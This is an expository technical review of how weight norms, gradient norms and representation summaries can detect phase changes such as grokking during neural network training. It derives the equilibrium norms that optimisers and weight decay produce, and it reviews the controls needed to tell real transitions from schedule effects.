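# Weight and Gradient Norms versus Representation Summaries for Detecting Phase Changes in Neural Network Training

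## Training phase changes and the measures used to find them

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over thousands or millions of small steps. Most of the time it improves gradually, but sometimes it goes through a phase change, in which what it computes or represents changes quickly relative to the rest of training. To detect phase changes, researchers look for scalar measures, which are single numbers they can compute at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). Some of these are norms, which measure the overall size of the network's weights or of the gradients used to update them. Others summarise the activity inside the network while it processes a set of inputs. Recording norms takes almost no extra computation, but they also change with the settings of the training procedure. The main question in comparing the two is whether summaries of the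 activity work better.

### How a network trains

A network's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and most of them are in matrices, with at least one matrix per layer. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. The gradient is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to every parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient $g$ on a small random batch of examples and moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. A learning-rate schedule varies $\eta$ during training, usually with a short rise followed by a long decline.

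Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. AdamW, the optimiser in most grokking experiments, applies it separately from the gradient. It also replaces $g$ with a running average of recent gradients, divided parameter by parameter by an estimate of their typical size. With $u$ for this rescaled gradient and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta u - \eta\lambda\theta .$$

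The last term does not involve the loss, so weight decay can be changed mid-run without altering the loss function or how the optimiser computes its gradient. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) uses this method. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, common values in this literature, the term removes a thousandth of every weight at each step.

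A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input, and together they form that layer's representation of the input. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size before the next layer receives them. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant changes their norm but often leaves the network's output unchanged.

### Phase changes in training and in physics

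The term "phase change" does not specify what has to change or how to detect it. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, define a phase transition as a period containing an inflection in the loss curve, with no later return to chance performance. This definition is easy to apply, but it means that all other measures have to be judged against the loss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, use the term for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, without assuming that the two shift together or that either shifts abruptly. Grokking, the standard test case, needs this wider definition because the inside of the network changes over thousands of steps before its behaviour does.

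In the stricter sense used in statistical mechanics, a phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, as an appendix to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains, and a finite system shows a softened version of it. A steep curve from a single network therefore cannot establish a transition in this sense. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that evidence for one requires a variable that serves as system size, an order parameter (a number that distinguishes the two phases), and a check that the change sharpens in the expected way as the size grows.

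Bi and colleagues treated the modulus of an arithmetic task as the system size, varied the share of examples used for training, and trained 50 networks per condition. Curves for different moduli crossed near a common share of about 0.4, and the growth of fluctuations there favoured a real transition over a smooth crossover. The results did not settle whether the transition was continuous or first-order. But this boundary separates networks by how much data they had, and it was measured at the end of training. It does not show how sharply a single network changes from one training step to the next, which is the change a detector has to find.

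### Grokking on modular addition

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the arithmetic from the table alone. Trained on half the table, the network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out entries improved very little before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million.

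Modular addition has since become the usual example. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so 100 plus 20 modulo 113 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, and computed each gradient on the whole training set, so each step was one epoch, a full pass through the data. Training accuracy soon reached 100% as the network memorised its examples. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

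The delay depends on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test loss fell together when there was enough training data, and that their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other regulariser. However, the network in Power and colleagues' slow division run generalised without weight decay.

Studies date the rise in test accuracy by grokking onset, the first step at which accuracy passes a threshold, but they use different thresholds. Power and colleagues use 99%. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes an early detector, uses 95%. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires 98% at three consecutive evaluations, because at high learning rates accuracy can pass the threshold and then drop back below it.

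### Why researchers want a detector

In grokking, test accuracy already shows when the phase change happens, so the task is used to test other detection methods. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* (ICLR Blogposts) reasons that a method that misses such a clear shift will probably miss subtler ones.

A phase change may barely show in the loss. One example is the formation of induction heads in language models. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text, and induction heads are those that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, as described by Barez and colleagues, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During that window the models became much better at using earlier context,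 but the overall loss showed only a small bump. Such a bump is also ambiguous because, according to ICLR Blogposts, a batch of gibberish in the training data can produce one too.

Averaging can hide abrupt changes. If a network learns many small skills abruptly but at different times, its mean loss over all of them can fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens throughout training, and they recover some of the hidden changes by grouping examples whose losses move together. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose validation loss looked smooth while its phrase-level performance went through clear transitions.

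A detector would also save researchers work, because working out how a network implements a skill takes a lot of effort for each checkpoint. A researcher who knows when the skill appeared can compare the checkpoints before and after, and treat the components that changed as candidates for the mechanism. Detection also matters for safety. If a capability can appear within a short stretch of training, tests on an earlier checkpoint offer limited assurance about the finished model.

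### Progress measures built for one task

For modular addition, researchers have measures that follow the change closely, because they know the algorithm that the network ends up with. Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the weights and activations. The network converts each input $a$ into $\sin(w_k a)$ and $\cos(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It combines the waves for $a$ and $b$ into waves for $a+b$ by the trigonometric addition formulas, and it scores each candidate answer $c$ by a weighted sum of the terms

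$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every term reaches its maximum when $c$ is the correct answer, so the terms add up there and largely cancel elsewhere. The study's main network used five key frequencies, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$.

Two progress measures follow from this. Both start from the network's raw output scores for all pairs of inputs, which a Fourier transform splits into waves in $a$ and $b$. Restricted loss is the loss computed from only a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and it is low once the general algorithm works. Nanda and colleagues compute excluded loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies. Memorised answers should spread over all frequencies and survive the removal, so excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network shifts to the algorithm.

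On the main run the two measures divide training into three periods:

- Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together: the network memorises.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. The network is building the general algorithm.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, test loss drops suddenly as the network sheds what it had memorised.

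The network therefore changed over about 8,000 epochs in a way that the ordinary loss curves did not show, and the sudden part of the change came at the end.

Barak and colleagues introduced progress measures in 2022 as quantities that improve smoothly ahead of an abrupt change in behaviour. Progress measures are hard to use as a general tool because building one requires knowledge of how the network solves its task. Restricted and excluded loss rely on key frequencies taken from the finished network, so they could only be applied to earlier checkpoints of a completed run. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures are specific to small networks on one task and cannot predict when the change will come. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended both measures to other group operations, but this first required an account of the algorithm for those operations.

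A measure can also transfer successfully to a new task without giving an early signal. Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to a task in which the network judges whether two integers have the same parity. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, at the end of a plateau that lasted thousands of epochs in their example run.

### Scalars that need no knowledge of the task

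The alternative is a task-agnostic scalar. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* defines these scalars as quantities computed from a model's parameters, representations or outputs, and compares 53 of them. Most task-agnostic scalars in use belong to one of five families.

| Family | Computed from | Data needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | parameters of one layer or of the whole network | none | square root of the sum of squared weights |
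| Gradient norm | gradient of the loss | usually one training batch | length of the gradient vector |
| Weight-spectrum measure | singular values of a weight matrix | none | effective rank of the matrix |
| Representation summary | activations of a layer | a probe set | effective rank of the activations |
| Output measure | the network's predictions | a probe set, often with answers | log-probability of the right answer |

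The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Effective rank summarizes these values, or the corresponding spectrum of the activations, as a rough count of the directions that matter. Researchers use the same inputs, called a probe set, at every checkpoint so that a change in the measure reflects a change in the network rather than the data.

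Published diagnostics often mix the families. Hu and colleagues track 14 statistics of the weights, including norms and singular-value summaries. *ILDR* logs a weight norm, a slow-moving average of the gradient and the entropy of the weights' singular values alongside its proposed representation measure. The distinction still matters when interpreting the results. Doubling every weight in a matrix doubles its norm but leaves the entropy of its normalised singular values unchanged, so that entropy does not capture overall scale, which weight decay changes. Measuring how the network responds to actual inputs requires activations or outputs.

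Bi and colleagues use a representation summary as their order parameter, comparing the variance of the activations in the five strongest directions with the variance in all the others. They prefer it to the strength of Fourier components because it is basis-agnostic, meaning that it does not assume in advance which coordinates will make the solution simple. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) instead track the network's outputs, using the distribution of log-probabilities it gives to the right answers on 100 fixed examples.

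A few measures are not in the table. One is the local learning coefficient, which estimates how degenerate the loss is around the current weights (roughly, how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss). Computing it requires both the parameters and the data.

### Dating, warning and explaining

Researchers use these scalars to date transitions, warn of them, and explain them. Dating a transition means locating it in a completed run, with every later checkpoint available for comparison. Warning of one means raising an alarm using only the record up to that moment. The useful quantity is the lead time, the number of steps between the alarm and the event. Explaining a transition means identifying what caused it, which usually requires an experiment that changes the suspected cause.

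A measure can accurately rank training runs by when a phase change occurs but give little advance warning of it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed and tested what predicts the step at which each one learns to copy repeated sequences. Two candidates were the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token, a known building block of induction heads, and the step at which training loss crossed the best threshold chosen in hindsight. Both ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the attention head gave a median lead of 975 steps and the loss gave only 50, so the loss was in effect detecting the event as it happened. Howe therefore reports both ranking skill and lead time.

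Lead times also depend on the threshold used to define onset and on how often the network is evaluated. On the same run, an onset threshold of 99% gives a longer lead than one of 90%. *ILDR* evaluates its networks every 100 steps, so it cannot resolve differences of less than 100 steps. According to Barez and colleagues, in nearly all demonstrations of early warning, researchers first studied the finished network and then traced the signal back through saved checkpoints.

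Explaining a transition requires more than predicting it. A measure can move before every transition because the two share a cause, and it would then predict transitions well but explain little about them. Wang and colleagues state explicitly that their measure is meant to flag the period of change, and they leave the reason for the change to other work.

### What a detector has to pass

The measure should at least change at the transition, and if a different seed makes the transition earlier or later, that change should shift with it. A quantity that drifts throughout training will cross some threshold before onset in every run, and a single run is not enough to distinguish it from a measure that tracks the transition.

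A measure should also give no signal in negative controls, which are runs that fit their training data but never generalise. What the lack of a signal shows depends on how the control was made. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses random labels, which leave no rule to find. Other controls withhold data. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a transformer trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97 reached 100% validation accuracy at step 9,100, while one trained on 15% was still near zero after 25,000 epochs. Such a run might still generalise later, though. Power and colleagues found on another operation that removing one percentage point of the data increased the time to generalise by 40–50% when 25–30% of the data was available.

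*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* switches off weight decay in its control runs. This is the weakest choice of control for judging a weight norm, because switching off decay itself changes the norm. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the norm kept growing without decay. The two groups of runs would therefore differ in weight norm even if the norm had nothing to do with generalisation.

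The most demanding controls are runs that look as if they are about to change but do not. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful by itself, and trained ten networks that could not develop induction. The previous-token signal raised a false alarm in all ten, though it had raised none in a simpler language. When the alarm also required an early gain in copying behaviour, there were no false alarms. With only ten runs, however, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of about one in four.

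Finally, the measure should not change when only the optimiser settings change. This is hard to test because learning rate and weight decay also affect whether and when a network generalises. Researchers can compare settings over a period when the network's behaviour and representations stay the same, or hold the norm fixed and see whether the alarm still works. On Howe's grokking runs, an alarm based on weight norm gave useful warning under ordinary training, but its median lead time fell to zero once interventions separated the norm from the outcome.

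## How optimisers and regularisation move weight and gradient norms

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different weight norms. For example, a hidden unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$ computes $b\cdot\mathrm{relu}(ax)$, where the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. When $a$ is positive, the output depends on the weights only through their product $ab$. The pairs $(a,b)=(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ therefore give the same output for every input $x$, but their squared norms are 13 and 37.

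Every hidden ReLU unit in a larger network has this freedom, with $a$ standing for its incoming weights and $b$ for its outgoing ones. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, call it rescale symmetry and derive its consequences for training. In gradient flow (the idealised limit of infinitely small steps) without weight decay, the quantity $\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$ stays constant. It is −5 for $(2,3)$ and −35 for $(1,6)$, so training this way cannot move a network from one pair to the other. Two runs that learn the same function can therefore end with different norms just because they started with a different balance between layers.

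Weight decay and finite steps break this conservation law. Decay shrinks the difference exponentially, while each finite step adds a term proportional to the gap between the two layers' squared gradient norms. Kunin and colleagues tested the resulting formula on VGG-16, an image classifier, and its predictions matched the measured curves almost exactly. With strong enough decay, the difference went to zero. In the two-weight example, if the loss holds the product at 6, decay moves the weights towards $a=b=\sqrt6$, where the squared norm is 12, the smallest possible value for that product. If a run started from $(1,6)$, its squared norm would fall from 37 to 12 while its output stayed the same.

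### The equilibrium norm of scale-invariant weights

Normalisation layers allow even more freedom. The weights just before one are often scale-invariant, meaning that $L(cw)=L(w)$ for any positive constant $c$, with no compensating change elsewhere. Differentiating this with respect to $c$, and then with respect to $w$, gives two facts about the gradient:

$$\langle \nabla L(w), w\rangle = 0, \qquad \nabla L(cw)=\tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(w).$$

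If rescaling the weights doesn't change the function the network computes, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and halving the weights doubles the gradient norm.

As van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, weight decay cannot simplify a function that does not depend on the size of its weights. It instead changes how far each step turns the weights. An SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ at norm $\lVert w\rVert$ has the same effect on their direction as a step at norm 1 with learning rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, called the effective learning rate. Without decay, the norm grows and the effective learning rate falls. In an image classifier described in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs, which corresponds to a tenfold rise in the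 first layer's squared norm.

The size the norm settles at follows from expanding one SGD step with weight decay, $w' = (1-\eta\lambda)w-\eta g$:

$$\lVert w'\rVert^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\lVert w\rVert^2-2\eta(1-\eta\lambda)\langle w,g\rangle+\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the shrinkage from weight decay. The middle term is zero for scale-invariant weights. The last term is always positive, because a finite step at right angles to the weights moves them slightly further from the origin.

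Let $G$ be the gradient norm that the same weights would have if rescaled to norm 1, so that $\lVert g\rVert=G/\lVert w\rVert$. Since $\eta\lambda$ is small, its square is negligible. The norm then stops changing when the loss from decay equals the gain from the step, $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\eta^2G^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Solving gives the equilibrium norm and, from it, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm:

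$$\lVert w\rVert^4=\frac{\eta G^2}{2\lambda},\qquad \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}} .$$

The equilibrium is stable because weight decay removes more than the optimiser steps add when the norm is above it, and less when the norm is below it. But the ratio has no term for the data, the loss or what the network has learned.

If $\lambda=0.1$ and the learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, as it might over a schedule, the equilibrium ratio of gradient norm to weight norm rises from 4.5 to 14. If $G$ stays the same, the weight norm falls by a factor of about 1.8 and the gradient norm rises by the same factor, even though the network has learned nothing new. A log of either norm would show a clear trend, which would begin sharply if the learning rate dropped in one step.

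Van Laarhoven derived the equilibrium by assuming that training had converged. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identifies a contradiction: at equilibrium every step still turns the weights by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, so training has not converged. The paper proves that the norm approaches its equilibrium value under a weaker condition, that $G$ stays roughly steady over the stretch of training in question. An equilibrium norm is therefore not evidence that the network has finished learning. In a convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the measured norm and angle per step agreed closely with the predictions at a fixed learning rate.

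The weight norm can be slow to reach equilibrium. After the learning rate drops by a factor $k$, the squared norm has to shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and decay removes at most a fraction $2\eta\lambda$ of it per step. So the new equilibrium is at least $\ln(k)/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps away, where $\eta$ is the new, lower rate. In the example above, that is about 5,800 steps. Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80 of a ResNet-50 run. The angle reached its new value within 15 epochs of the first cut, but after the later cuts, it did not get there before training ended. When they repeated the run and divided the scale-invariant weights by $\sqrt[4]{10}$ at each cut, the norm reached its new equilibrium immediately. Each division reduced the weight norm by 44% in a single step without changing the function the network computes.

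The strongest evidence that the weight norm can vary independently of performance comes from Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*. They argue that the product $\eta\lambda$ of learning rate and weight decay, which they call the intrinsic learning rate, controls where normalised networks settle, and that settling takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. They trained two copies of an image classifier, halving $\eta$ at seven points in one and $\lambda$ at the same points in the other, so that $\eta\lambda$ stayed equal across the two. For most of training, the two had almost the same accuracy and effective learning rate $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. By the end their learning rates differed by a factor of 128, so their weight norms must have differed by a factor of about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.

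Li and colleagues also found that training and test errors settled soon after the norm did. A norm that has stopped changing therefore suggests that a normalised network has reached the steady state for its current settings. This is useful for planning a schedule, but it gives little information about when the network acquired a particular ability.

### AdamW and Muon

AdamW changes the calculation, because its rescaling makes the length of the update almost independent of the length of the gradient. If updates are perpendicular to the weights on average, the balance becomes $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2=\eta^2\lVert u\rVert^2$, and

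$$\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{\eta\,\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lambda}.$$

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives this for a random walk, assuming that noise from the choice of batch dominates the gradient and that the distribution of gradients does not change over time. Under these assumptions $\lVert u\rVert^2$ equals the number of weights, so the typical size of a single weight is $\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$. Here $u$ has to include everything that one gradient eventually contributes, because momentum (the running average of gradients) spreads each gradient's effect over many steps. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the squared length of an individual update is only about a nineteenth of $\lVert u\rVert^2$, so using the logged update length in the formula gives too small a norm.

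When the squared norm is away from equilibrium, the gap shrinks by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step, which gives a relaxation time of $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. The power of $\eta/\lambda$ in the equilibrium norm and the effect of a schedule both depend on the optimiser.

| Optimiser | Equilibrium norm is proportional to | Does it also depend on gradient size? | Fall in norm when $\eta$ drops tenfold |
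|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$ | yes | 1.8 times |
| Adam with decay added to the gradient | $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/3}$ | yes | 2.2 times |
| AdamW | $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/2}$ | no | 3.2 times |
| Muon, idealised | $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/2}$ | no | 3.2 times |

Changing the optimiser between two runs can therefore change the size of the weight norm and how it responds to the schedule, even if the networks learn the same thing. For scale-invariant weights, multiplying the weight norm by some factor divides the gradient norm by the same factor.

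Language models fit this theory fairly well, though many of their weights are only approximately scale-invariant. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with AdamW and found that the norms of its attention weights rose while the learning rate was rising and fell as it declined. In a separate comparison, they ran AdamW with $(\eta,\lambda)=(0.002,0.2)$ and $(0.004,0.1)$. The second setting has the same product $\eta\lambda$ but four times the ratio $\eta/\lambda$, so the theory predicts the same angular step and twice the norm. The training losses nearly overlapped, and the norms of two attention matrices in the layer they examined roughly doubled.

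In AdamW at equilibrium, the relative size of updates depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ only through their product $\eta\lambda$, which is why *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) treats weight decay as a second learning rate. The two settings are not interchangeable away from equilibrium or for parameters that do not decay. When Kosson and colleagues held $\eta\lambda$ constant on a small image classifier, accuracy still varied quite a bit, partly because biases and other undecayed parameters respond to $\eta$ alone.

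The random-walk assumption matters more for grokking. Many of those experiments, including Nanda and colleagues' modular addition run, compute the gradient on the whole training set, so there is no batch noise and the updates can point in a consistent direction for a long time. This makes the formula's equilibrium value unreliable, but the relaxation time is still useful because it depends only on the decay term. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$ it is 500 steps, so almost nothing remains of the initial norm by step 10,000. If $\eta$ and $\lambda$ have stayed constant, any change in the norm after that must come from a change in the updates, which could carry information about learning.

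*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a related measure of weight scale. Late in training, the learning rate and weight decay set the level of this measure. While the measure is rising earlier in training, its growth depends on how consistently the optimiser moves the weights along their current direction, which depends on the data and the loss. The rise is therefore the more promising place to look for signs of a phase change. Warm-up, the initial increase in learning rate, also has its largest effect on the norm during this rise.

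Muon, an optimiser that has replaced AdamW for weight matrices in many recent large runs, removes the gradient's size. It sets all nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix to 1, so the length of an update depends on the matrix's shape and the learning rate. In a normalised layer, each gradient is perpendicular to the weights at which it was computed. Muon's updates are not perpendicular to the current weights, because momentum includes gradients from earlier steps and the current weights already contain the updates made from them. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, measured the alignment between updates and weights and found that Muon's updates increase the norm by more than a calculation assuming perpendicular updates predicts. Using the measured alignment instead gave predictions close to the observed norm for most of the run.

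In Apte's largest model, with 932 million parameters, the typical weight size fell by about 60% from its peak under ordinary constant weight decay. In a second, otherwise identical run, Apte multiplied the decay by $\eta/\eta_{\max}$, the current learning rate as a share of its peak, and the weight size stayed almost flat. By the end, the weight sizes in the two runs differed by a factor of 5.4. Their best validation losses were 2.675 and 2.630, a difference that matters for the cost of training but is much smaller than the difference in norm.

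In the same run, the norm adjusts more slowly as the learning rate falls. At the peak learning rate of 0.0048 and decay of 0.1, its relaxation time is about 1,000 steps. At the final learning rate, a tenth of the peak, it is about 10,000 steps under constant decay and 100,000 under scaled decay. After roughly step 300,000 of 376,000, the norm could no longer keep up with its moving equilibrium. A kink in the norm at that stage could come from this lag rather than from a change in the network's behaviour.

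### The late rise in gradient norm

The gradient norm often rises towards the end of long language-model training runs. In a single pass over a large corpus, it depends mostly on batch noise and the scale of the weights, and neither has to fall. The expectation that gradients vanish near a minimum comes from training on small datasets, which a network passes over many times until it fits them.

*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) explains the climb with the ratio derived above. When a schedule lowers the learning rate $\eta$, $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$ rises, fastest as $\eta$ approaches zero. The actual ratio follows this value for most of training. Near the end it lags, because the low learning rate also slows the adjustment, but it still rises steeply.

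The first test used ResNet-50 and SGD at a constant learning rate. The layers started with different ratios, and all the normalised ones converged to the predicted value and stayed there. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly, the ratios followed the predicted value as it changed, then rose sharply at the end. Defazio extends the argument to AdamW by weighting each parameter according to Adam's rescaling, but this version ignores momentum and assumes that the rescaling changes slowly.

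Defazio also removed the predicted curve, which is stronger evidence than observing it. The correction multiplies $\lambda$ by $\eta/\eta_{\max}$, the rule that Apte later applied to Muon. The learning rate then cancels from the equilibrium ratio, leaving $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta_{\max}}$. Defazio trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens. Under AdamW, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training and the weight norm fell quickly. The corrected version largely removed the rise in gradient norm and kept the weight norm much steadier. It also reached a lower loss, so the correction changed the course of training as well as the measured norms.

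This explanation has two limits. On ResNet-50, the correction removed the sharp rise at the end but not a slow upward drift over the whole run, and Defazio leaves the cause of that drift open. The theory also assumes that a normalisation directly follows each set of weights. The language model's layers do not match this arrangement exactly, but Defazio treated every linear layer except the output layer as normalised. The correction still worked, which suggests that approximate scale invariance is enough for the effect to appear, but we still cannot tell how much of a given rise in another model is due to this effect.

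The rise also depends on training length, and a run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show it. A gradient-norm alarm calibrated on short runs could therefore go off in every long run.

### Batch size, clipping and Adam's rescaling

Researchers usually measure the gradient norm on one batch, and a batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\Sigma$ the covariance of single-example gradients, the expected squared norm on a batch of size $B$ is

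$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_B\rVert^2=\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the total variance over all parameters. Suppose $\lVert g\rVert^2=1$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=1{,}000$. A batch of 100 gives an expected squared norm of 11, and a batch of 1,000 gives 2. The root-mean-square norm falls from 3.3 to 1.4 although the network and the true gradient are the same. Some training runs raise the batch size partway through, and this alone would produce a step in the logged gradient norm.

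Batch size also affects the weight norm, but less strongly. Under SGD, the $G$ in the equilibrium formula is the norm of the batch gradient, including noise. If the numbers above describe the gradient at unit weight norm, moving from the smaller batch to the larger one lowers the equilibrium weight norm by a factor of about 1.5. Under AdamW, the equilibrium is less sensitive to batch size because the optimiser divides out the overall size of the gradient.

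Measuring the gradient norm at two batch sizes separates the true gradient from the noise. If the squared norm is 11 at batch size 100 and 2 at batch size 1,000, solving the two equations gives a squared true gradient norm of 1 and a per-example noise variance of 1,000. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) shows how to do this with little extra computation when several devices share a batch. The norm on each device before averaging gives the small-batch value, and the norm after averaging gives the large-batch value. Single estimates are noisy, so the method keeps running averages of both quantities. For a single scale-invariant layer, the weight norm cancels out of the ratio of noise to squared true gradient, because both scale as $1/\lVert w\rVert^2$. In that paper, the ratio was consistent across batch sizes but not across learning rates.

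Many runs clip gradients, shortening any whose norm exceeds a limit $c$, to prevent a single bad batch from doing damage. The norm logged after clipping is $c$ whether the original norm was just above the limit or twenty times as large, so only the norm before clipping is useful. Clipping also affects the weight norm. If every SGD step is clipped, each update has length $\eta c$ and the equilibrium becomes $\lVert w\rVert^2=\eta c^2/(2\lambda)$, so the weight norm scales with the square root of the learning rate, as it does with AdamW.

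With Adam, the raw gradient norm is a poor measure even of how far the weights move. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the gradient norm by 10, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent size and takes practically the same steps. A sudden change in the gradient does affect step size, because the denominator is a running average over many steps and adjusts slowly. At the common decay rate of 0.999, a tenfold jump in the gradient raises the denominator by only 5% on the first step. If the larger gradients persist and keep pointing the same way, the updates are about five times their usual length after ten steps. A sudden spike in the gradient norm can therefore disturb the weights substantially, while a slow tenfold rise would have almost no effect on them.

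The squared gradient norm of the whole network is the sum of the squared norms of its layers, and each scale-invariant layer contributes $G^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Layers whose weights have shrunk the most therefore dominate the total, whether or not anything is changing in them.

### After the network has fitted its training data

Grokking happens after the network has fitted its training data, when norms behave unusually. One reason is that weight decay can make normalised networks unstable. When the loss is close to zero, the gradient is small, so the steps add little to the norm, but decay keeps shrinking it. As the norm shrinks, the loss surface gets steeper, with the gradient scaling as $1/\lVert w\rVert$ and the curvature as $1/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Eventually a step of the usual size overshoots and the loss jumps. The large gradients that follow push the norm back up, the network fits the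 data again, and the cycle can repeat.

Li and colleagues saw this in an image classifier trained on 1,000 pictures with full-batch gradient descent, so random batches could not be the cause. The network easily reached 100% training accuracy but could not stay there. Grokking experiments often combine a small training set with long training under weight decay, so if the network has normalisation layers, researchers should check whether this mechanism caused a spike in loss or gradient norm before treating the spike as a sign of reorganisation.

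In networks without normalisation, the weight norm can instead keep growing. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives a higher probability to the right answer. In a ReLU network with $D$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $c > 0$ multiplies the output scores by $c^D$. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights therefore raises its confidence and lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

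For two classes, the loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one. Raising the margin from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045. In a two-layer network, this takes only a 41% increase in weight norm and lowers the gradient norm about a hundredfold. The middle term in the expansion of the squared norm is no longer zero, because the descent direction has a component along the weights, so each step increases the weight norm.

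Under plain SGD, this growth slows as the gradient fades. Adam rescales the fading gradient, so the weights can keep growing at a steady pace until the gradients are too small for the rescaling to work. Weight decay stops the growth once the shrinkage it causes balances the growth from the updates. Adam's rescaling is one possible explanation for the continued growth that *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports without weight decay. In this regime, the weight norm rises and the gradient norm collapses long after training accuracy has stopped changing, and both trends would look much the same whether or not the network later generalised.

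### Corrected measures

For a scale-invariant layer, the simplest way to correct the gradient norm for weight scale is to multiply it by the weight norm. The product is $G$, the gradient norm at unit weight norm. It does not depend on the scale of the weights, so using it would remove the part of a late rise that comes purely from weight scale. The product still contains batch noise, so it also needs the two-batch correction. For weights that are not scale-invariant, it does not have this interpretation.

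The relative update size, $\lVert\Delta w\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$, measures how much a step changes the weights relative to their norm. It works for any optimiser and makes layers of different scale comparable. But it depends directly on the learning rate, and at equilibrium the hyperparameters determine it almost completely. In AdamW, it is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. The relative update size could therefore stay flat even if the network reorganised itself during equilibrium.

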